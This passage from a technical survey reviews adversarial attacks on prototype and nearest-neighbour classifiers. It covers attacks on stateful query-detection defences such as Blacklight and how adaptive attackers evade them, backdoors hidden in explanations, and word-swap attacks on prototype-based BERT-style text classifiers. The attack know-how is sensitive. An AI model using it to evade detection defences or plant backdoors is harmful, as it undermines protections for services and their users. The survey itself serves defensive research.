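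Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of features within each CIFAR-10 class to the spread between classes. A low ratio means tight, well-separated classes. On clean images, an undefended network had the lowest ratio of the six models they tested, at 0.029, compared with 0.082 for an adversarially trained network. Yet the undefended network's accuracy under attack was zero. On attacked images, its ratio rose to 0.597, while the adversarially trained network's rose only to 0.161.

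### Separation as a substitute for adversarial training

Mustafa and colleagues (2019) proposed the prototype conformity loss, which is used to learn the class prototypes along with the network and maximise the distances between them. Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, note that adding this loss at the output was not enough to make the network robust, so Mustafa and colleagues imposed similar constraints on hidden layers and combined the method with adversarial training.

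Serban and colleagues list a reported accuracy for that combination of 42.6% on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent (PGD) at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, and 91.8% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 20.2% under attack and 68.3% on clean images. In the same comparison, adversarial training alone reached 45.8% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on CIFAR-100, though with a different network. Even on the reported figures, the benefit of the combination was in clean accuracy.

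The robustness did not hold against AutoAttack, a stronger suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) built and RobustBench uses. They ran it on a large collection of published defences, and it reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained with the prototype conformity loss to below 1%. This was an extreme case, but according to Khan and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of 49 deterministic defences, and by more than 30 percentage points for eight of them.

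Pang and colleagues (2020) proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which uses evenly spread class centres that are fixed before training. Training pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, and the classifier returns the class with the nearest centre. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied adaptive attacks on thirteen defences, including this one, and Serban and colleagues cite that study as showing that the method is not effective.

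### Attacking the distances directly

Defences of this kind are easy to test badly, because the attack that works on ordinary networks may have no useful gradient. An ordinary network turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, and the standard attack lowers the probability of the right class. An evaluator can do the same with a prototype classifier by treating the negative squared distance to each centre as an output:

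p_j = exp(−‖φ(x′) − c_j‖²) / Σ over k of exp(−‖φ(x′) − c_k‖²)

Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 to its own centre and 201 to the only rival. The probability of the rival is then about e^(−200), which is too small for the 32-bit arithmetic that networks normally use, so the probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD with gradient-sign steps works with a tiny gradient, because it uses only the sign, but not with a zero one. Moving the centres further apart gives more images a zero gradient, and this alone can make a defence look more robust.

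Increasing the distance to the correct class's centre avoids the dead zone, but it does not direct the features towards another class's centre. They may end up in an empty region where the correct centre is still the nearest.

A better attack picks a rival class t and minimises the quantity that decides between the two classes:

‖φ(x′) − c_t‖² − ‖φ(x′) − c_y‖²

Let φ(x′) be the features of the perturbed input, c_y the centre of the true class and c_t the centre of a rival class. The label changes once ‖φ(x′) − c_t‖² − ‖φ(x′) − c_y‖² is negative for some rival. Expanding the squares cancels the ‖φ(x′)‖² terms and leaves a constant plus 2(c_y − c_t)·φ(x′). The gradient with respect to the features is therefore 2(c_y − c_t) everywhere, however confident the classifier is. It grows with the distance between the centres, so moving them further apart strengthens the attack's signal. The attacker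 can try each rival class in turn and keep the best result. Only the network that maps pixels to features can still obstruct the search.

### Repulsive prototypes

Serban and colleagues relied most on separation. Before training, they used gradient descent to push the prototypes as far apart as modest computing resources allowed. They then trained a ResNet-18 on clean images only, with a loss that depends on how close each image is to its own prototype. The table gives their results at 8/255, and the last column shows PGD with five times as many steps.

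| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | repulsive prototypes | 92.0% | 51.3% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 73.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | repulsive prototypes | 71.7% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

If these figures were right, placing ten points in advance would give almost the robustness of adversarial training with no extra computation. The best adversarially trained model in the CIFAR-10 comparison reached 56.6% robust accuracy, with a much larger network and a clean accuracy of only 84.9%.

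There are two reasons to doubt the reported robustness. First, the attack defined by Serban and colleagues raises the model's loss, which measures only closeness to the correct prototype. The attack therefore pushes an image away from its own class without steering it towards another. Second, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost 3 points between 20 and 100 steps, so the 20-step attack had not converged.

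Accuracy also declined unusually slowly as the perturbation limit grew. The CIFAR-10 model kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy when the limit doubled to 16/255, and its accuracy fell more slowly than that of an adversarially trained network. Serban and colleagues interpreted this as extra resilience. However, an attack that often misses adversarial examples would produce the same curve, and they did not test limits large enough to show whether the attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

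They argued against gradient masking mainly with a transfer test. They made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-18 and passed them to the prototype model, which classified 72.5% correctly, compared with 51.3% under the white-box attack. A transfer attack that lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack would have revealed a problem. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence against masking, because images made for a single undefended network often transfer poorly to a network trained in another way.

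The robustness was also sensitive to the output dimension. After 100 passes through the training set, accuracy under attack was 48.7% with a 100-dimensional output and 38.7% with a 200-dimensional one, although clean accuracy was about 91% in both cases. Serban and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting. They did not run AutoAttack or an attack on the difference between distances, so the 51.3% is best treated as an upper bound, and the true accuracy under attack may be far lower.

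### Prototypes on top of adversarial training

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues added prototypes to adversarial training. In their method, Adv-DPNP, each prototype is also the weight vector for its class in the network's final layer. Training uses a clean version of each image and a version altered by PGD. The clean version updates both the network and the prototypes, while the altered version updates only the network. The network thus learns to map altered images close to the prototypes learned from clean ones. The loss also penalises differences between the predictions on the two versions.

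This design is easier to test than a defence with a separate distance rule. The squared distance from the features to a prototype is

‖φ(x)‖² − 2c_j·φ(x) + ‖c_j‖²

and the first term is the same for every class. If all the prototypes have the same length, so is the last. The nearest prototype is then the one with the largest product c_j·φ(x), which is exactly the output of an ordinary final layer. Attacks on ordinary outputs, including AutoAttack, therefore target the distances as well.

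The table compares Adv-DPNP with other training methods on the same ResNet-18 architecture, under AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between predictions on clean and altered images, and MART gives extra weight to misclassified images. AT-HE adds a constraint that places features and class weights on a sphere. The last column gives the smallest angle between the weight vectors of any two CIFAR-10 classes.

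| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.00% | 76.24% | 0.00% | 75.5° |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% | 64.9° |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% | 73.2° |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% | 74.1° |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% | 58.5° |
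| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% | 94.5° |

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of Adv-DPNP's robustness. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 48.20%, and the full Adv-DPNP method adds less than one point. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP adds 0.41 points, and AT-HE and MART both do better. Adv-DPNP's gain in clean accuracy over plain adversarial training is somewhat clearer, at 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.86 on CIFAR-100.

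Even these gains may not come from the prototypes. The term that penalises different predictions closely resembles the one in TRADES, and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not train a version without the prototype terms. Differences of a few tenths of a point could also come from chance variation between training runs, which they did not report.

Separation contributes little to robustness, as the angles show. With ten classes, the smallest angle between prototypes can be at most 96.4°, and the prototypes in Adv-DPNP are almost that far apart. The weight vectors in TRADES are 20° closer together, but its accuracy under attack is only 0.18 points lower. The smallest angle in the undefended network is larger than in any of the four adversarially trained baselines, yet the undefended network has no robustness.

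Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also checked for gradient masking more thoroughly than Serban and colleagues had. PGD reached a 100% success rate at large perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, going from 20 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 53.33% to 52.45%, and attacking the full training loss instead of the classification loss changed it from 53.68% to 53.39%. AutoAttack still found adversarial examples for about another 3% of the images, so PGD had missed some even though its results were stable and the model had useful gradients.

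### Limiting how far features can move

Khan and colleagues went after the stretch factor L. For each training image x, they create a noisy copy z and add a penalty whenever the features move too far:

max{ ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² − L²‖x − z‖², 0 }

Using random noise needs only one extra pass through the network, whereas adversarial training has to run an attack on every image. But random noise is weaker, because it rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

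Their experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the prototypes. They trained each network with a standard linear output layer, once with the penalty and once without, and then froze the network. They compared three classifiers on the frozen features: the linear layer, a linear support vector machine, which maximises the gap between classes, and a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class. The prototypes are images that pass through the same network as the input. The prototypes did not influence the features, so any difference between the classifiers comes from the decision rule and the attack on it.

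On MNIST, both components seemed to help. The table gives the mean l2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to flip the label.

| Decision rule | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| Nearest prototype | 1.57 | 2.93 |

The prototypes increased the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification by a factor of about 1.7, and adding the penalty increased it by a further factor of 1.9. Under PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.20, the network with both kept about 53% accuracy, while accuracy fell to nearly zero for every network without the penalty.

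The benefit of the penalty largely disappeared on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the mean change needed to fool the prototype classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, the penalty raised the mean from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation, and clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. Fooling the prototype classifiers still took larger changes than fooling the linear ones on both datasets. But under PGD on Imagenette, the support vector machine with the penalty was the most robust model at the perturbation limits where accuracy was still substantial.

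Khan and colleagues contradict themselves about the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. They describe a clear benefit from the penalty at small limits in their results section, but deny that there is one in their discussion. The finding that the penalty helps the prototype classifier on MNIST doesn't depend on the CIFAR-10 result.

One likely reason for the weak results on photographs is that the networks did not satisfy the constraint. Khan and colleagues set the limit L at 0.032. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the noisy copies violated it, and the features moved on average 0.081 times as far as the image, two and a half times the limit. On MNIST, 25% violated it. The noise was in random directions, so the ratio could be much larger in a direction chosen by an attacker. A heavier penalty reduced the violations but also lowered clean accuracy, which fell from 78% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on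 Imagenette when the penalty's weight was increased a hundredfold.

Khan and colleagues also used only one random start per attack and did not run AutoAttack. They attacked the linear classifiers using the usual classification loss and the prototype classifier using its own loss, so some of the prototypes' apparent advantage could come from a weaker attack.

They report that in early experiments they mistakenly included the noise penalty in the loss that the attack maximised. Because the attack was partly optimising a term that doesn't affect the label, the models looked much more robust than they were. An attack on a prototype classifier should target the terms that decide the label and leave out those used only for training.

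### Attacks on the explanation

Many developers choose prototypes for their transparency. The system can show a user the stored images that an input resembles, and the user can judge whether the comparison makes sense. An attacker can therefore target the explanation as well as the decision, which could hide a manipulated decision or make users distrust a correct one.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked PrototypeDL, a network that compares each input with a set of learned prototypes, 15 in their MNIST experiments. They looked for a small change to the image that keeps the label but scrambles the distances. Their attack maximises

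D(x′, y) − λ · R(x′, y) − ξ · L(x′, y) − α · ‖h(x′)‖

Here h(x′) is the list of distances to the prototypes, D is the average distance to the prototypes of the correct class y, R is the average distance to all other prototypes, and L is the classification loss. The last term prevents all the distances from growing together.

In one example, a handwritten 2 was 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes for that digit before the attack. Afterwards, those distances were 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still labelled the image a 2. Over the whole test set, altered images were about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the closest other class. The attack's l-infinity limit was 0.3, which is large even for MNIST.

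The attack works because PrototypeDL's final layer combines the distances to all 15 prototypes using learned weights, rather than returning the class of the nearest prototype. Many different sets of distances can therefore lead to the same label. A strict nearest-prototype classifier always predicts the class of the nearest prototype, so an attacker could not make the two disagree.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the model instead of the input. Their first target was ProtoViT, which classifies bird species by matching parts of a photograph to stored parts of training images. During training, ProtoViT replaces each learned prototype with the features of the most similar part of a training image, so that each prototype can be shown as a real picture. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the stored bird parts with parts of car photographs and then retrained only the final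 classification layer.

Accuracy fell most on the smallest of three networks, from 84.5% to 77.8%. On the other two, it fell only from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 87.2% to 85.7%. In one case, the model correctly recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. What a person sees in a prototype may therefore have little to do with what the network measures. A user could still easily accept the explanation if shown small patches with matching colours.

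This attack shows that a person who inspects the prototypes and finds them sensible has not checked how the model decides. It does not make the model mislabel birds. PIP-Net, another network in this family, has no step that replaces prototypes with image parts, so this manipulation does not apply to it.

Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Net with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, here a small patch in a corner of the image. They continued training the network on ordinary medical images and on copies with the patch and the opposite label. One version also trained the network to give the same explanation with and without the patch, which hid the reason for the changed diagnosis. Another version let the explanation change so that it pointed to misleading evidence.

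On photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones, the patch changed the prediction in about 85% of cases, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most 5 percentage points. The explanations differed more from the original model's for images with the patch than for images without it, by a factor of only 1.3 in the concealed version and 26 in the misleading version.

The attacks on explanations need different kinds of access:

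| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | the input | reading the trained model's parameters |
| Car prototypes | the stored prototypes and the final layer | changing the parameters |
| Backdoor | the network, and later the input | influence over training or its data |

Only the attack by Zheng and colleagues assumes a fixed model, which is the usual setting for adversarial examples. The other two attacks matter when a developer downloads a model or has an outside company train one. Robustness to small input changes offers no protection in those cases, because the attacker has already altered the model that the defender is testing.

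### Prototype classifiers for text

Learned prototypes have also been tested on text, though less demandingly. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) replaced the output layer of three language models (BART, BERT and Electra) with one that classifies using distances to learned prototypes. They tested the models with five existing black-box attacks, which misspell words or swap them for similar ones while trying to preserve the meaning. The datasets were film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and Wikipedia descriptions (DBPedia).

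When the attacks ran directly against each model, the prototype version was harder to fool in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The table gives TextFooler's success rates. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms and was usually the strongest of the five attacks.

| Dataset | BART | With prototypes | BERT | With prototypes | Electra | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
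| AG News | 76.5% | 62.2% | 88.8% | 70.5% | 87.9% | 70.2% |
| DBPedia | 71.9% | 45.5% | 61.3% | 41.0% | 75.3% | 35.6% |
| IMDB | 100.0% | 73.1% | 99.9% | 79.8% | 99.3% | 78.0% |

The improvement is consistent, but the attacks still succeeded against most of the film reviews and news articles. Each attack searches for words that affect the model's output. None uses the distances to the prototypes or tries to move a text towards a prototype of another class, though an attacker with the model's parameters could do both.

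Sourati and colleagues also ran a static test of the prototype versions, using altered texts that had fooled three other language models. Prototypes usually helped in this test too, but training an ordinary model on altered texts generally helped more. This agrees with the results on images, where training on attacked examples contributed far more than the prototypes did.

Sourati and colleagues found that models were less robust when training pulled texts more tightly around the prototypes, and also when they had very few prototypes. The first finding goes against the reasoning behind the image defences. They measured this only with black-box attacks, but it is further evidence that compact classes do not by themselves make a classifier hard to fool.

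## Attacks on defences that compare each query with earlier ones

The defences described so far process each input separately, so an attacker's failed attempts don't make the next one harder. A stateful defence stores past queries and checks them for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example. It can only work against black-box attackers, because an attacker who has a copy of the model can search offline.

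### Why black-box attacks send similar queries

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can estimate one from the model's outputs. The NES attack, which takes its name from a method called natural evolution strategies, adds small random changes u_1 to u_n to an image and computes

∇L(x) ≈ (1/(σn)) · Σ over i of L(x + σu_i) · u_i

where σ sets the size of the changes and L is a loss calculated from the probabilities that the service returns. Changes that raise the loss count for more, so the sum points roughly in the direction of increasing loss. The estimate is only accurate if the changes are small, so the n queries look almost identical.

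If the service returns only a label, the attacker also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling more images around each altered one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes default settings under which one gradient estimate takes 200 queries. The boundary attack does not estimate a gradient, but it moves along the border between two classes in small steps, so its queries also resemble each other.

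### Banning accounts

Chen and colleagues built the first defence on this observation. They assumed an attacker who sees only labels and can open new accounts, but at some cost, such as the cost of a new phone number or credit card. The defence keeps a separate record for each account and cancels the account when it detects an attack, so the number of detections is the number of accounts an attacker has to pay for.

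Comparing pixels would be easy to evade, since a slight rotation changes many of them. So they trained an encoder E, a network that places similar images close together, by minimising

‖E(x_i) − E(x_p)‖² + max{ m² − ‖E(x_j) − E(x_n)‖², 0 }

Here x_p is a rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed copy of x_i, while x_j and x_n are unrelated images that the encoder should keep at least m apart. For each query, the defence averages the encoder distances to the 50 nearest earlier queries and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the defence would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

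The tests used targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. Ordinary attacks always succeeded eventually, but NES triggered an average of 6,377 detections over 325,200 queries, and the boundary attack triggered 288 over 14,720.

Their adaptive attack, query blinding, transforms each query so that the defence doesn't match it to earlier ones but the model should still give it the same label. NES with random brightness changes succeeded 55% of the time, with 264 detections. The most successful version used a trained network to produce the variations and succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 detections. The same attack triggered only 12 detections when the defence compared pixels instead of encoder outputs, so the encoder improved detection.

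However, the large numbers of detections mostly reflect how many queries these attacks needed. The defence cannot act until an account has sent 51 queries, and dividing the ordinary attacks' query counts by 51 gives almost exactly the reported detections. The defence therefore caught these attacks as early as it could, but an attack that needs 150 queries would require only three accounts.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested newer attacks on this defence without disguising the queries. SurFree, which uses only labels, succeeded every time with an average of 146 queries and three accounts. Square, which also uses probabilities, succeeded 98% of the time with two accounts. Both accept any wrong label, which makes their task easier than the original one. But HSJA, a targeted attack that uses only labels, needed just 21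 accounts.

### Matching fingerprints across accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker can open any number of accounts and send millions of queries. It therefore keeps one record for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values into coarse bins, which removes most tiny changes. It then flattens the image into one row of values and slides a window, 20 values wide for CIFAR-10, along it. A one-way hash function turns the contents of each window into a number, called a hash, that reveals nothing useful about them. A CIFAR-10 image produces 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as the image's fingerprint. It is usually configured to reject a query that shares more than half of its fingerprint with any earlier query.

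Suppose an attacker's change moves 1% of the colour values, spread evenly over the image, into a different bin. A window of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the two fingerprints share about 41 of their 50 numbers and Blacklight rejects the query. If 5% of the values change bins, only 36% of the windows stay the same, so the fingerprints share about 18 numbers and Blacklight accepts the query.

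Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against attackers who were unaware of it. Most attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.05 and could make up to 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected most of them within two to six queries, and the boundary attack within 40 on average. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, even if the attacker kept sending queries after each rejection. The same attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the defence of Chen and colleagues, which clears its record of earlier queries after each detection and so flagged fewer than 2% of the queries.

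Blacklight was also tested against a simulated attacker who estimates every gradient perfectly and therefore needs very few queries. It detected all the attacks modelled on the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 81% of those modelled on projected gradient descent.

Blacklight's hash function includes a random value that the defender keeps secret, so an attacker cannot calculate a query's fingerprint and optimise against it. But the attacker can still see which queries Blacklight rejects.

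### Learning the right spacing from rejections

Feng and colleagues used those rejections to adapt existing attacks. Their attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, which defence the service uses, or whether it has one. A rejection suggests that a query was too close to an earlier one, so the attack first sends trial queries to find roughly the smallest spacing that usually avoids rejection. It then uses that spacing and replaces any query that the defence still rejects. The same approach applies to sampling for a gradient estimate, choosing the size of each step and searching for the border between classes.

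They adapted six attacks. NES, HSJA and QEBA had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as success for Square, SurFree and the boundary attack. Besides Blacklight, they tested PIHA, which compares summaries of local image texture, and IIoT-SDA, which compares malware files laid out as images. The limit was 0.05 for images and 0.2 for malware, and each test used 100 inputs. CelebaHQ is a set of face photographs. The table gives success rates, and the query counts are averages over successful attempts.

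| Dataset | Defence | Best ordinary attack | Best with query blinding | Range of the six adapted attacks | Best adapted attack (mean queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 0% | 33% | 81–99% | NES (1,540) |
| CIFAR-10 | PIHA | 29% | 35% | 67–99% | Square (191) |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 0% | 25% | 38–100% | NES (10,551) |
| ImageNet | PIHA | 28% | 22% | 46–100% | SurFree (1,892) |
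| CelebaHQ | Blacklight | 0% | 14% | 73–100% | NES (7,719) |
| CelebaHQ | PIHA | 39% | 0% | 70–100% | SurFree (175) |
| Malware | IIoT-SDA | 91% | 14% | 30–100% | Square (615) |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise from almost 0% to almost 100%, which is accurate for Blacklight under the best attack on each dataset. But PIHA and IIoT-SDA already let some ordinary attacks through. Several adapted attacks also remained weak or needed many queries on ImageNet. The adapted versions of HSJA and QEBA each succeeded against Blacklight only half the time, and averaged 27,620 and 37,924 queries respectively.

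The ordinary attacks also had to stop at the first rejection. Letting SurFree try another query instead raised its success against Blacklight from 0% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet, without changing the spacing. NES, HSJA and QEBA stayed at 0% under the same change, so attacks that estimate gradients did need the new spacing.

The attacks on feature distance in earlier sections mostly relied on gradients of the features, whereas Feng and colleagues' attack needs only acceptances and rejections. Chen and colleagues had considered an attacker who learns about the encoder from account bans, but estimated that each account would reveal only about 5.6 bits, so learning the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts. Feng and colleagues' attacker needs far less information because it only has to find a few workable distances, rather than reconstruct the similarity measure.

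Changing Blacklight's settings did little to stop the attack, which still had success rates of 63% to 95% on CIFAR-10 when Blacklight was combined with PIHA. The approach may also work on text. Blacklight reduced TextFooler's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 0%. A preliminary adapted attack reached 78%, but changed 20% of the words on average.

### Catching attacks without rejecting legitimate queries

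A defender can require queries to differ more, but legitimate users also send similar images, such as several photographs of the same object. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight reject images that shared about 30% of their fingerprints with an earlier query, instead of 50%, its false positive rate on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

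Some of the same researchers studied this trade-off mathematically. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, begin with a simple model. In one dimension, natural images cluster around whole numbers, and the defence rounds each query to the nearest whole number. It raises an alarm when a query rounds to the same number as an earlier one. An attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to a natural image. The detection rate D and false positive rate F then satisfy

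D ≤ 1 − 2 · (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − F)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If F is 0.1%, the defence can detect at most 95% of queries with β = 0.25, but only 38% with β = 1. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% would raise the second figure only to 44%.

They also prove a bound for a broad class of similarity measures in any number of dimensions. At low false positive rates, the bound rules out almost perfect detection only when the attacker's noise is about as large as the average distance between two natural images. Attackers use much smaller changes, so the bound has little relevance to realistic attacks.

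Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images each from ImageNet and a large set of small photographs. Detecting more attack queries always meant rejecting more natural images, and wider spacing worsened this trade-off. On ImageNet, both defences performed poorly once β exceeded 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

Wider spacing also makes the estimated gradient less accurate, so each step raises the loss by less. A stateful defence can therefore slow an attack that it can't stop. In tests by Feng and colleagues, NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1,540 with Blacklight. Commercial services charged about $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the extra cost was less than a dollar. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues reported was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

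### Judging the whole sequence

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, tried to avoid this trade-off by looking at groups of queries. Their defence links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a low threshold. Over time, an attack produces a large connected group, while most ordinary queries stay isolated or form small groups. The defence looks for groups whose links have an unusually high total similarity. A neural network then examines the shape of any suspicious group with more than 15 queries, to reduce false alarms.

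Suppose an attacker sends 301 queries, and each one after the first has a similarity of only 0.2 to its closest predecessor. A defence with a threshold of 0.5 would accept them all, even though their similarities add up to 300 × 0.2 = 60. Two nearly identical photographs from a legitimate user might have a similarity of 0.9, which exceeds the threshold, but their total would also be only 0.9.

The attacks of Feng and colleagues succeeded on average 4.08% of the time across MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebaHQ, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. Within the 4.08% average, the highest rates were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. Some of these attacks finished within ten queries, before a recognisable group of queries could form.

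The defence also wrongly rejected far fewer legitimate images that resemble each other. When Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted the frames of ordinary face videos as separate queries, it rejected 0.23% of them, while Blacklight rejected 31.68% and PIHA 23.66%. Feng and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.2% for Blacklight on unrelated photographs, so a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what users normally send.

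The low attack success rate of 4.08% is weaker evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues used the earlier attack with its default settings, which adjusts the spacing of queries but doesn't try to keep groups small or disguise their shape. They had also trained the neural network on sequences from the same six attack algorithms. The result therefore shows that the defence stops an attack designed for other defences, but the defence could be much less resistant to one designed for grouped queries.

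Li, Zhang and colleagues are also too optimistic about how long a patient attacker would need. The defence clears its record every 24 hours, so an attacker could send a few queries each day and stop before detection. They estimate that this would take 333 days, by dividing an average of 6,721 queries per attack by the roughly 20 queries needed for detection. But SurFree needed only 167 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, and the defence took about 45 queries to detect it, so the same calculation gives less than four days.

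### Attacks that leave no trail

Comparing queries cannot detect a transfer attack, because the attacker creates the adversarial image offline on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Feng and colleagues exclude transfer attacks from their tests.

Chen and colleagues proposed combining query records with adversarial training on examples made for several other models. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.05, this reduced the success rate of transferred Carlini–Wagner examples from 59.1% to 16.4%. It also raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%, a serious drawback for a service whose users are mostly honest.

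An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues queried widely spaced, randomly chosen points around an image, trained a small local model on the answers, and attacked that model offline. Only 14% of these attacks succeeded, even though any wrong label counted as success. But they triggered 82 detections each, fewer than any other attack they tried on the full defence.

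## What can be proved about nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers

A certificate proves that no change below a stated size alters the decision on a given input. It therefore holds against every attacker limited to such changes, including one who knows the whole defence, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Useful certificates are hard to compute for most neural networks. They are easier to compute for classifiers that compare an input with stored points, because simple geometry determines the decision, at least when the classifier measures distance directly on the pixels.

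### The boundary between two stored points

Suppose a classifier stores two points, a from the input's own class and b from another class, and returns the label of the closer one. The attacker needs a change δ that brings x + δ at least as close to b as to a:

‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖²

Expanding both sides cancels the ‖δ‖² terms and leaves

2δ·(b − a) ≥ ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²

The product δ·(b − a) is at most ‖δ‖·‖a − b‖, and it reaches that value when δ points in the direction from a to b. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

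(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)

For x = (1, 0) and stored points a = (0, 0) and b = (4, 0), the squared distances from x are 1 to a and 9 to b. The stored points are 4 apart, so the formula gives (9 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 1. This matches the distance from x to the boundary, which is the line halfway between a and b, where the first coordinate is 2.

The triangle inequality alone gives a cruder bound of half the difference between the two distances, which is the bound used earlier for learned prototypes. In the example, this also gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1. But if x is at (1, 3), its distances to a and b are 3.16 and 4.24, so the bound is only 0.54, although the boundary is still 1 away. The exact distance to the boundary is the cruder bound multiplied by (‖x − a‖ + ‖x − b‖)/‖a − b‖, so the cruder bound is poor when the stored points are much closer to each other than to the input.

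Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* that if the attacker's limit uses a different norm from the classifier, only the denominator in the formula for the smallest change differs. For an l-infinity limit, the denominator uses the sum of the absolute coordinate differences between a and b instead of their Euclidean distance. For example, if x and a are both at (0, 0) and b is at (3, 3), the smallest l2 change is 18/(2 × 4.24) = 2.12, and the smallest l-infinity change is 18/(2 × 6) = 1.5.

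### Exact attacks through Voronoi cells

Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point. A classifier with k = 1 gives the whole cell that point's label, so the size of the smallest adversarial change to an input x is the distance from x to the nearest cell with a different label.

Considering only one pair of points can badly underestimate this distance. If the earlier example also has a point of the input's own class at (3, 0), the boundary facing b moves from 2 to 3.5, and the smallest successful change grows from 1 to 2.5. The formula for a and b still gives 1, which is a valid but loose lower bound.

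Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, turned this geometry into an exact attack. A cell has flat sides, one for each neighbouring stored point, so membership of the cell is a set of linear constraints on x′. For every cell with a wrong label, the attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to x′ lying in the cell

and keeps the smallest solution. Each of these problems is convex, which means that standard solvers can find its true minimum. Since the attack covers every region with a wrong label, its result is also a certificate that no smaller change works.

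The difficulty comes with larger k, because the decision then depends on which k stored points are nearest, and each possible set of k points can have its own region. With 2,000 stored points, there are 2,000 regions for k = 1, up to 1.3 billion for k = 3 and up to 265 trillion for k = 5.

Yang and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate version, which searches only the regions containing the 50 nearest training points with a different label. It provides no certificate, but with k = 1 the mean l-infinity change it found was at most 0.003 above the true minimum on each of nine two-class datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Older attacks found much larger changes. On MNIST 1s against 7s, with each image reduced to 25 numbers, the true minimum averaged 0.070. An attack that moved straight towards the nearest example of the other class averaged 0.161, and a black-box attack averaged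 0.251.

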